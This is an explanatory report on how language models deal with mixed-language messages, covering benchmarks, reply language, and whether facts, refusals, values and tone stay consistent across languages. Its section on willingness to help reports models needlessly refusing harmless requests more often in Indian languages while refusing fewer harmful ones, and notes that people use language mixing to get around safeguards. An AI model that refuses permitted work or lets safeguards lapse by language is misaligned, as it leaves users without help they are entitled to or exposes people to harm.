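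A sensible default is to answer in the matrix language and keep the user's own terms where they are natural. For the laptop question, that means a Hindi answer that uses "battery" and "upgrade", as many Hindi speakers would. OLA's scoring allows this. The answer should probably be in Latin letters because the user wrote that way, though someone who types like that for convenience may prefer to read Devanagari. The model can mix more if the user asks for it or responds well to a little mixing.

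### What developers' documents imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its general rules about instructions affect which language a model should reply in, although applying them this way takes some interpretation.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source, with the company's own rules first, then instructions from the application's developer, then those from the user. If a bank tells its chatbot to reply only in English, a customer's request for Spanish doesn't override that. But the model should also consider the purpose behind an instruction, which could matter if the bank hadn't thought about Spanish-speaking customers.

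Commands in quoted text have no authority, so a sentence in the Korean article telling readers to answer in Korean should not affect the summary. This rule is about commands, but it fits the idea that the user's instruction should determine the language of an explanation.

A later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same source. Suppose the user in the lease conversation had written "Please answer in English" at turn two. The Spanish question at turn five doesn't clearly withdraw that request, since someone may find it easier to ask in Spanish but need the answer in English for a landlord. When it is unclear whether a user has moved on, OpenAI wants the model to assume the earlier context still applies. English would therefore be the better guess here, though Spanish was right when the user had made no such request.

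Under the same version, models should make a safe guess when a request is ambiguous, state assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, and avoid trivial questions. This favors answering most mixed-language messages without asking a question first.

Users can also change some defaults without an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples. If reply language works the same way, a user can change it to Spanish just by starting to write in Spanish.

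OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. The company removed most of the detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on users' preferences, according to the German news report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026). It also added a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, Newsroom America, 2026).

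This could help with languages, because a model that remembers how someone normally writes has more information than a single mixed sentence provides. It could also lead a model to answer an English question in Spanish because the user wrote in Spanish last week. The new guidance warns against this kind of mistake in general terms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the guidance as using a person's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the current request.

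Written guidance doesn't guarantee behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic includes a similar warning in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out its intentions for its Claude models. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to look beyond the literal wording of a request to its intent. GPT-5.1 came out a few weeks later, yet in OLA it used the wrong language to answer nearly four out of five English questions containing Korean nouns.

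## Do models understand mixed-language questions as well as single-language ones?

Models usually answer mixed-language questions somewhat less accurately than the same questions in English, but often more accurately than the same questions in the user's other language. The size of the gap depends on the model, the language, and which language supplies the grammar.

### CodeMixQA

The test with the widest range of languages is CodeMixQA, which Winata and colleagues released in January 2026. It starts from SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions in English with short, checkable answers. One question is, "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" GPT-5.2 rewrote 1,000 such questions as mixtures of English and one of 12 other languages, from Spanish to Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu each appear both in their own script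 and in Latin letters, which makes 16 versions.

GPT-5.2 wrote four mixed-language versions of every question. For one, it replaced up to half of the words at random. For the other three, it mixed the languages naturally, with no grammar restriction in the first, English grammar in the second, and the other language's grammar in the third.

Eleven models then answered the questions. Mixing languages lowered their scores by an average of about 11% relative to the original scores, or a little over two points out of 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8 and GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 22.2. Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 32B hardly changed, but they scored only about 8 in English, so their scores had little room to fall.

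Native speakers rated a sample of the questions from 1 to 5 for how natural they sounded and how well they kept the original meaning.

| How the question was mixed | Average model score | Naturalness | Meaning kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not mixed (English) | 16.9 | – | – |
| English grammar | 14.9 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Whatever sounds natural | 14.6 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Random | 14.5 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
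| The other language's grammar | 14.4 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

The models did best on the mixtures that people found least natural. Those mixtures were also the least faithful to the original questions, so clearer questions don't explain the better results. A developer who tests only on English sentences with foreign words dropped in may get a misleadingly high score, because few bilinguals would write that way.

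Naturalness ratings vary a lot by language. Mixtures that used English grammar scored 1.09 in French but 4.02 in Spanish. The Spanish annotator found "What posición was Everton in" fine, but not "In which año did". Most languages had only one annotator, so some of this variation may be personal taste.

The evidence that English grammar is easier for models is weaker. The difference is half a point, and nearly all of it comes from GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Among the other nine models, the average difference is less than 0.1 points. Llama 3.3 70B did better with the other language's grammar, scoring 17.7 compared with 16.4 for English grammar.

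### Is the problem the mixing or the other language?

CodeMixQA compares mixed questions only with English ones. If a model does worse on a Korean-English question than on the English version, it may have trouble with mixing, or it may just be weaker in Korean. Telling these apart requires also testing the model on the same question entirely in Korean.

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison for nine of the languages. (This is a different team from the one that recorded Korean learners of English.) One example is the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The English-grammar version is "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", with the title in Korean. The Korean-grammar version has the title in English and the rest in Korean.

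Ten open-weight models averaged 14.8 out of 100 on the English questions, 11.3 on mixtures with English grammar, 8.7 on mixtures with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 on questions only in that language. These scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so they aren't comparable with the CodeMixQA scores above. Someone who mixes English into a Korean question is therefore likely to get a better answer from these models than someone who writes only in Korean.

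Three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, were exceptions. They did worse on mixed questions that used the other language's grammar than on questions entirely in that language. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, scored 10.4 on the mixed questions and 11.8 on the unmixed ones. Mixing itself seems to make questions harder for these models.

The scoring may also exaggerate the differences. Answers had to be in English, so a model that understood the question and answered it correctly in Korean would probably have lost points for using the wrong language.

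Research on Indian languages supports this. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called IndicKLAR and asked nine open models its 2,619 simple factual questions, such as which continent the Arab League is in. Each question came in English, in an Indian language, and in a mixture that kept the Indian language's grammar but used English for many content words. Accuracy was up to 50 percentage points lower in the Indian languages than in English, but on the mixtures it stayed within about 5 points of English. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the gap between English and the Indian languages is probably narrower for larger ones.

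Both tests, like CodeMixQA, mostly measure recall of facts. A model can miss a question because it doesn't recognize a name in another script, even if it understands the rest. Such a mistake is fairly weak evidence of how well the model would advise the user with the slow laptop.

### Foreign nouns in English, and English nouns in other languages

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, used tasks that depend less on obscure facts: a reading comprehension test, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns in the English text with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. They also put English nouns into text in those four languages.

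The results for Llama 3.1 70B show both directions. The figures are the share of correct answers across the three tests.

| Text given to Llama 3.1 70B | Arabic | German | French | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| English with nouns from this language | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| This language with English nouns | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
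| This language only | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Foreign nouns made English text harder for all eight models tested. English nouns usually made text in other languages easier, especially for models that were weak in those languages. Mistral 7B's score in Arabic rose from 0.35 to 0.48, while the score of ALLaM 7B, a model built for Arabic, rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. English nouns lowered only one score, Qwen 2.5 7B's in Chinese, which fell from 0.56 to 0.55.

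Llama scored nearly as well in German and French as in English, but it scored slightly lower on English with German nouns than on German alone. Qwen 2.5 72B had a larger gap, scoring 0.65 on English with French nouns and 0.68 on French alone. Weakness in French can't explain why the mixed text scored lower than pure French, so the mixing itself, or the slightly odd sentences it produced, must have lowered the score.

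Random replacements did no more damage than grammatical ones, though Mohamed and colleagues had expected them to do more. When about 20% of words were replaced at random, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67 or 0.68, slightly higher than with the grammatical noun replacements. The two methods may not have replaced the same number of words, so this doesn't prove that grammar is irrelevant.

Warning the models that the text would mix languages helped in some cases and hurt in others. Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 0.65 to 0.71 on English with French nouns, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on English with Chinese nouns. Instructions about reply language had similarly unpredictable effects in the OLA tests. Training on mixed text gave the smaller Llama 8B a modest but steadier improvement.

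### Conversations that people actually wrote

Software generated all of these questions, partly because natural ones are hard to find. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers, used 2,242 questions made by swapping English dictionary words into Hindi sentences, because the researchers couldn't obtain any natural Hindi-English questions.

For *PINGPONG*, Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) paid groups of two to four people to chat for 15 minutes on the messaging platform Discord about an assigned topic, mixing languages whenever it felt natural. They collected 100 conversations for each of five language combinations, three of which involve three languages.

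In the human conversations, one person may dominate, send several messages in a row, or reply to a much earlier message. GPT-4o's imitations mixed languages nearly as much by the usual measures, but the speakers took turns neatly and rarely replied to older messages. People rated the human conversations as more natural, at roughly 2.7 versus 2.1.

Models then answered multiple-choice questions about a conversation, summarized it, and sorted it into one of five topics. The table gives the best score any model achieved on each task, with reasoning turned off and no worked examples. The summary score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with human-written summaries.

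| Languages | Questions | Summaries | Topics | Most common topic's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesian, English | 27.7% | 0.250 | 68.7% | 32% |
| Javanese, Indonesian, English | 43.6% | 0.248 | 55.6% | 40% |
| Sundanese, Indonesian, English | 91.9% | 0.291 | 58.6% | 48% |
| Hausa, English | 82.8% | 0.243 | 55.6% | 51% |
| Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic, French | 52.5% | 0.106 | 56.6% | 24% |

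These low scores are hard to interpret. Qwen 2.5 7B got only 4.6% right on the Indonesian-English conversations, though guessing among the five options would give 20%. It got 90.9% on the set that adds Sundanese, a language with far less training text. Language difficulty can't plausibly explain that gap. The questions differed between sets, and all of them required outside knowledge as well as the conversation. One option was always "No correct answer", which was never right for the questions counted here, so a model that chose it too often would do worse than chance.

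The topic scores also call for caution. Just over half of the Hausa-English conversations were about daily life, so a program that always answered "daily life" would have come within five points of the best model.

Turning on reasoning mostly helped. Qwen3 8B improved from 8.7% to 21.4% on the Indonesian-English questions and from 31.7% to 46.7% on the Javanese ones. PingPong has no single-language versions of the same conversations, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from mixing. The published scores also cover only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

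### What causes the errors?

Adding English nouns to Arabic text raises models' scores, which would not happen if mixed text simply confused them. A better explanation is that models understand and recall more through English, so English words help wherever they appear and replacing them lowers scores.

The amount of English in the questions may explain why two studies found opposite effects of heavier mixing. In CodeMixQA, models tended to do better on more heavily mixed questions. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, found the reverse for English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. The most heavily mixed versions in CodeMixQA usually had English grammar, and these contained more English. In the CodeMixQA questions that Park and colleagues used, about 59% of the text was English when the grammar was English, compared with 40% otherwise. Das and colleagues mixed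 their text more heavily by replacing more of the English. In both cases, models scored better when the questions contained more English, though neither team tested this explanation directly.

Neither native script nor Latin letters consistently gave better results across the models tested. GPT-4.1's scores on the four Indian languages in CodeMixQA differed by less than 0.7 points between the two. Other models did clearly better with one script, but which one varied by model. In Bengali, switching from native script to Latin letters lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 17.7 to 11.8 and raised Gemma 3 12B's from 7.4 to 9.7. When Mohamed and colleagues put nouns from two languages into the same English exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher with Arabic and Chinese nouns (0.72) than with French and German ones (0.70).

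One disadvantage of Indian scripts is that software splits them into more tokens. Mazumder and colleagues found that the languages with the longest token sequences tended to have the lowest accuracy. But rewriting the questions in Latin letters helped only a little. Using English content words gave accuracy 10 to 20 points higher than either script alone, so word choice seems to matter more than script.

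Search software has trouble with mixed queries too. According to *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), a search model designed mainly for English lost about 10 to 15 points on mixed queries, whether the other language was close to English, like German, or distant, like Chinese. On one task, sorting search results for Japanese-English queries, its score fell from 60.2 to 25.8. A chatbot that looks things up could therefore fail on a mixed question because its search misses the right documents.

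Grammar also has an effect inside the model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and Park and colleagues measured whether the numbers for a mixed question were closer to those for its English version or its other-language version:

anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version.

The average was +0.25 for mixtures with English grammar and −0.32 for mixtures with the other language's grammar. The gap remained in two models when the researchers kept only questions with roughly equal amounts of each language. When they changed the word order but kept the same words, the words determined which version the question was closer to, and grammar affected only how much closer it was.

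Models tended to lose less accuracy on questions closer to the English version. To test whether this closeness helps, the researchers changed the models' internal numbers for the non-English words as the models processed each question, moving them partway towards the average for the English words in the same question. Scores rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all 13 models tested, more than when the researchers moved the numbers in a random direction. In one model, the change also helped when answers had to be in Korean or Spanish, so it wasn't just pushing the model to reply in English. The gains are small, but they are some of the best evidence that distance from English causes part of the loss.

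### Do newer models still have the problem?

Most of these results are for older or smaller models. The only proprietary model in CodeMixQA is GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the models in *Lost in the Mix* are from 2024 or earlier. The newest models with published scores on mixed-language questions appear to be Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Das and colleagues tested. Both were available by May 2026.

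Those tests cover seven tasks, including mathematics, sentiment analysis and detecting toxic text. The researchers started with 700 English items and replaced some of the English with words from each of the four Indian languages, written in Latin letters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | English | Light mixing | Medium | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% |
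| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Sarvam 30B (built for Indian languages) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |

Most of the loss occurs with light mixing. The three levels are labeled 25%, 50% and 75%, but they are closer together than those labels suggest, because their average code-mixing index rises only from 0.25 to 0.36. The comparison is again with English alone, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from models' weakness in the Indian languages.

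The published results also probably contain a mistake, because Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B have identical scores in every column, which is very unlikely for three different models. The rows for Claude and Gemini may still be correct, but small differences in the data aren't very reliable.

Opus 4.6 also replied mainly in English 36% of the time, even though the prompt told it to use the language and script of the input. In the Korean-English tests of reply language, models more often made the opposite mistake, avoiding English when they should have used it. Which mistake is more common may depend on the languages, the script or the task.

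No scores seem to be available yet for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but a higher overall score doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between single-language and mixed-language questions. Opus 4.6 lost 7.5 points under heavy mixing, almost as many as the 8.0 lost by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is years older.

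## What should stay the same when the language changes, and what may differ?

Suppose someone who speaks Hindi and English asks a chatbot to review a plan for a café. The reply can't and shouldn't be identical in both languages, but whether the café can afford its rent doesn't depend on the language. It helps to split a reply into four layers, because the case for keeping each one constant is different.

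| Layer | In the café example | Should it change with the language? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and conclusions | Whether the expected sales cover the rent | No |
| Willingness to help | Whether the model reviews the plan at all | No |
| Candor and values | How plainly it says the plan will probably fail | Mostly no |
| Tone and manners | Forms of address, jokes, how the reply opens | Yes |

### Facts and conclusions

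When people can check an answer, a difference between languages is normally an error. Models already answer factual questions less accurately in some languages than in others. But when a judgment depends on culture, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) point out in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that giving everyone the same answer may itself be a distortion.

Philosophers have pointed out that a question and its translation may differ slightly in meaning. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) considers whether a model that answers differently in two languages is inconsistent or is correctly following each language's use of words. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). A model can therefore say in English that a clear sky is blue and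 deny in Russian that it is *siniy* without contradicting itself. This defense works only if explaining the words resolves the disagreement, so it doesn't apply when a model recommends different doses of a medicine in two languages.

Some facts, such as tenancy law or the number for an ambulance, depend on where the user is, but language is a weak guide to location. A Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, and someone who mixes Hindi and English may live in Delhi or Leicester. A model that needs to know the country should use what the user has said, or state which country it is assuming.

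In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes a user who wants to attend a protest against new labor laws, but whose sister thinks it is dangerous. In English, the Chinese model DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. The greater risk of protesting in China could justify warning users there, but a user's language doesn't establish where they are. A Chinese speaker in Toronto would get the warning, and an English speaker in Shanghai would not.

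### Willingness to help or refuse

Whether a request is dangerous depends on what someone could do with the answer, which doesn't change with the language. If a model refuses something in English but provides it in Hindi, the refusal protects very few people, because translation is easy. Refusing a harmless request only in Hindi gives Hindi speakers a worse product.

Reasonable exceptions are mostly about place or meaning. A medicine may need a prescription in one country but not in another, and a word may be an insult in one language but innocent in another. The model has to understand what the person meant, which can be harder when a message mixes languages. "Deadline ne maar dala" ("the deadline has killed me") is an ordinary complaint about work, but a model that takes *maar dala* literally might treat it as an emergency.

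Current models can be too strict and too lax in the same language. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 200 harmless and 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. When the prompt said nothing about monitoring or testing, the models refused 6.9% of the harmless requests in the Indian languages, while every model's rate in English was below 3%. Yet on average the models refused fewer of the harmful requests in the Indian languages than in English. They seem to be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the Indian languages, because a model that was just more cautious would refuse more of both.

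Some of the needless refusals may have been misunderstandings, since the scoring counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal. The models were also fairly small, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without reasoning.

Rates of needless refusal vary a lot between models. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, an old version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates of the models tested. Newer models probably do much better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates among recent models. But a low overall rate can hide a higher one in a particular language, so developers should publish the rate for each language.

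Piper found that models sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, so the pattern isn't simply a split between English and other languages.

English-only safety training may partly explain weaker safeguards in other languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili trained a small reasoning model on about 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. Training on English examples raised its average safety score across five languages from 0.37 to 0.66. Translating the examples, including their reasoning, raised it to 0.83. This was a five-week project on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap may be different in larger models.

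People have also used mixed language to get around safeguards, as Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*. Safeguards should therefore work in every language, but models shouldn't treat mixing as suspicious, because almost everyone who mixes languages does so in ordinary conversation.

All the refusal rates above come from requests in a single language, and no comparable rates seem to exist for ordinary mixed messages. If needless refusals come from models' weak Hindi, adding English words should reduce them. If mixing itself is unfamiliar to models, or they have been trained to treat it as suspicious, they could needlessly refuse mixed messages more often than messages in either language alone.

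### Candor and values: Anthropic's study of Claude

It is harder to say whether a model should be equally blunt in every language, because bluntness is partly a matter of manners. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 13, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens in real use.

The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. They drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. An earlier study had identified 3,307 values, such as "encouragement" and "accuracy", in Claude's replies, and the researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in each conversation.

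Some values tend to occur together. Replies marked as warm are often also marked as encouraging, and less often as rigorous. Using these patterns, the researchers reduced the 339 values to four axes, each running between two contrasting groups of values.

| Axis | What the two ends mean | Languages at the ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against risk | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
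| Warmth or rigor | Positivity and care, or accuracy and precision | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Being open about uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident answer | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. The researchers controlled for the topic, the task and the values users expressed, so the results shouldn't just reflect Hindi speakers asking about different things or writing more warmly.

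In an example from Anthropic, two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may form different ideas of how good the plan is because Claude framed its assessment differently.

Part of this difference is harmless. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and more humor. But it also affirmed people's ideas and work more often, while in English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. A founder who misses those corrections loses useful information.

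The study's four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labeling, and it may have counted a polite Hindi phrase as warmth when a Hindi speaker would find it normal. The three models also differed, with Sonnet 4.6 the warmest and Opus 4.7 the most cautious, but these differences were small compared with the variation between conversations. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

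Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages have a larger share of professional writing. It also isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude's constitution describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language, and Anthropic doesn't know what speakers of each language would want.

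### Do models give different moral advice in different languages?

Other researchers have put the same moral or political questions to models in several languages, and their results partly disagree.

Piper found that chatbots' answers varied very little between languages. Professional translators put 15 questions, based on the World Values Survey, into five languages, and Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each question three times per language. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, every model in every language said it wasn't her fault. ChatGPT's advice to a parent who disapproved of a gay son was accepting and much the same in English, Chinese and Arabic.

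Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found that models' answers stayed the same across languages on some questions and changed on others. They used 24 European survey questions that people had already translated into eight languages, and varied details such as the order of the answers. Most of the models they tried were too erratic to be informative, so they concentrated on the seven most consistent. In every language, all seven rejected the idea that employers should favor men over women. But when asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. The models' answers also varied by language on questions about the duty to have children or care for sick parents.

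This may explain much of Piper's result. Many of the questions were about gender, sexuality and violence, where developers have probably trained models hardest to give a particular answer. On work and family duty, training may let answers vary more with the language. But Labat and colleagues tested older open models, so the splits could be smaller in current ones.

In tests, the personal advice models give has shifted modestly on average when the language changes. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 English questions from an online advice forum into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in the other languages. Most of the drop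 in confrontation was matched by a rise in the less direct approach.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata tested the effects of a user's language and country separately. Three models received ten dilemmas, about subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored the advice from 1 (community first) to 5 (individual first). For users who gave the same country, writing in the local language instead of English moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice about 0.14 points towards the community. It moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice by the same amount towards the individual, and GPT-5.4's advice didn't change significantly. The models should at least have moved in the same direction if language reliably brought out a culture's values.

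A model's judgments can differ little between languages on average and still reverse in many individual cases. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked models to judge whether the narrator of a story had behaved badly. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

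The researchers varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. On 847 dilemmas from Reddit, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. The figures were almost the same for a set of 1,048 Chinese dilemmas. In the set where each model was less stable, between 16% and 37% of its individual verdicts changed, depending on the model. Some of these verdicts might have changed after any rewording.

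In Chinese, the models ranked considerations such as harm and loyalty in nearly the same order but were usually more lenient, so they didn't seem to adopt a different morality. A developer might therefore be able to fix the problem by adjusting how harshly the model judges, which is easier than changing how it ranks those considerations.

### Universal standards or local ones?

Piper welcomes the similarity of models' answers across languages. On this view, a model is right to say that a daughter deserves an education as much as a son, and it shouldn't change that answer because many speakers of a language disagree. Shared answers also help people who disagree to keep arguing about the same reality.

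The obvious objection to a "universal" standard is that it reflects a particular culture. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries, and on most questions they fell outside the range of all the populations surveyed. Information about the user's culture changed how Claude framed its answer but not its position. Jeripity Venkata found that naming a country did shift Claude's advice, so the evidence on this point is mixed. If people from one culture write the rules and supply most of the training text, it is hard to call the result neutral.

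Even so, the variation that models show today is a poor substitute for local values, so people who want models to respect local norms should be unhappy with it too. Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini survey questions in many languages. Its answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion better in Western countries than elsewhere. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports only sparse and inconsistent links between models' judgments in a language and the values of its native speakers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that local-language prompts captured real cultural differences better in only two of the four models tested.

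A better approach is to treat local norms as part of the user's circumstances, whichever language the user writes in. Confronting a manager may get someone fired in one workplace and earn them respect in another, and good advice has to take that into account. A woman who explains in English that her family in Lucknow is arranging her marriage should get the same understanding and advice as a woman in the same circumstances who writes in Hindi.

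By this standard, GPT-5.4's behavior in the country test looks fairly sensible, because it responded to what users said about themselves rather than the language they used. Jeripity Venkata calls this a form of sycophancy towards a stated identity. The criticism is partly fair, because a country's name can trigger a stereotype. All three models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than survey answers from Japan would suggest. To avoid this, models should rely on details of the person's life where they are available, and ask about them when they would change the advice.

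A user's language is still some evidence of their background. Someone writing in Japanese probably has ties to Japan, and a model with no other information can reasonably guess so. This inference is much weaker for Arabic or Spanish, and weaker still for someone who mixes two languages. That person may belong to both communities, so a rule to follow the community's norms doesn't determine which norms apply.

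### Tone and manners

A model has to express tone differently in different languages. Hindi has three words for "you", from the respectful *aap* to the intimate *tu*, and a model writing Hindi must choose among them, which English doesn't require. A friendly English reply can sound rude or childish when translated literally into another language.

This also risks stereotyping. Plenty of Hindi speakers like blunt feedback, so a model should follow the user's own manner before any general idea of how Hindi speakers talk. A message that begins with *yaar* ("mate") is better evidence of the tone the user wants than a statistic about the language.

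Softer wording can gradually become different advice. Won and Hu give the example of someone whose boyfriend answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to." When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Asked to choose an action, it recommended a less direct approach in the first case and confrontation in the second.

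A bilingual friend could read the Hindi and English replies about the café plan side by side. One might open with a compliment and the other with the rent. If the friend would invest after reading one but not the other, the replies differ in substance as well as manners.

### Which version does a Hindi-English message get?

These studies mostly compare whole languages. Anthropic reports one profile for Hindi and another for English, but none for people who use both in the same sentence. Li and colleagues come closest by pairing English stories with Chinese reasoning, but each story was in one language. No published study seems to have tested whether models reply to a Hindi-English message more warmly, as they do in Hindi, or more rigorously, as they do in English, so any answer is an inference.

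The available evidence is conflicting. A model's internal representation of a mixed-language question tends to be closer to that of the all-Hindi version when the question has Hindi grammar. Park and colleagues found an effect of grammar in both Devanagari and Latin script, though its size differed between the two. This suggests that the user with the slow laptop, whose sentence had Hindi grammar, might get something like the Hindi profile. But the questions were all factual, and a model could represent a message as Hindi-like without replying more warmly.

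Models tend to reason in English about questions that mix languages. Li and colleagues found that the language a model reasoned in shifted its verdicts more than the language of the story did. Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in another language, and suspected that this made its answers more uniform.

The conclusion will most likely stay close to the English one, while the manners follow the reply language. That would be roughly the right behavior, though by accident. This is a low-confidence guess because it combines results from different models, tasks and language pairs.

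Researchers know even less about what happens when users switch languages in the middle of a conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, says that switching languages often makes models lose track of what earlier words referred to or reply in the wrong language. It calls culturally and linguistically consistent dialogue an open challenge. A switch could also change the advice a model gives. The model will probably stick to a verdict it has already given, because it can still see the earlier messages. Its answer to a new question asked after the switch seems more likely to be affected.

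The case for consistency is strongest when one person mixes languages. If the café owner asks about the rent in English and the menu prices in Hindi, both questions concern the same plan, and the norms of a language community can't justify a lower standard for the second answer. If that answer is gentler, the owner might also take the tone as a sign that the pricing is the better part of the plan.

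Researchers could easily test this by running the same conversation several times, changing only the language of the last message. They would also need to reword the message in its original language, because models sometimes change their advice after any rewording.

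## Why does a model's reasoning drift into another language, and does it help?

Language drift became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. R1-Zero solved hard problems well, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributed the mixing to the underlying model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen team had reported similar behavior in its reasoning model QwQ in 2024. Around the time of R1's release, users of OpenAI's o1 noticed that it sometimes reasoned partly in Chinese about questions asked in English. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so outsiders could do little more than guess at the cause.

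Models can switch languages because they are trained on multilingual text. They switch more after developers train them to reason. A likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers regardless of the language of the reasoning.

### A reward that ignores language

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The particular method, group relative policy optimization, works roughly like this:

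1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely in future, and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

Training also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the correct markers, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), but not for staying in one language.

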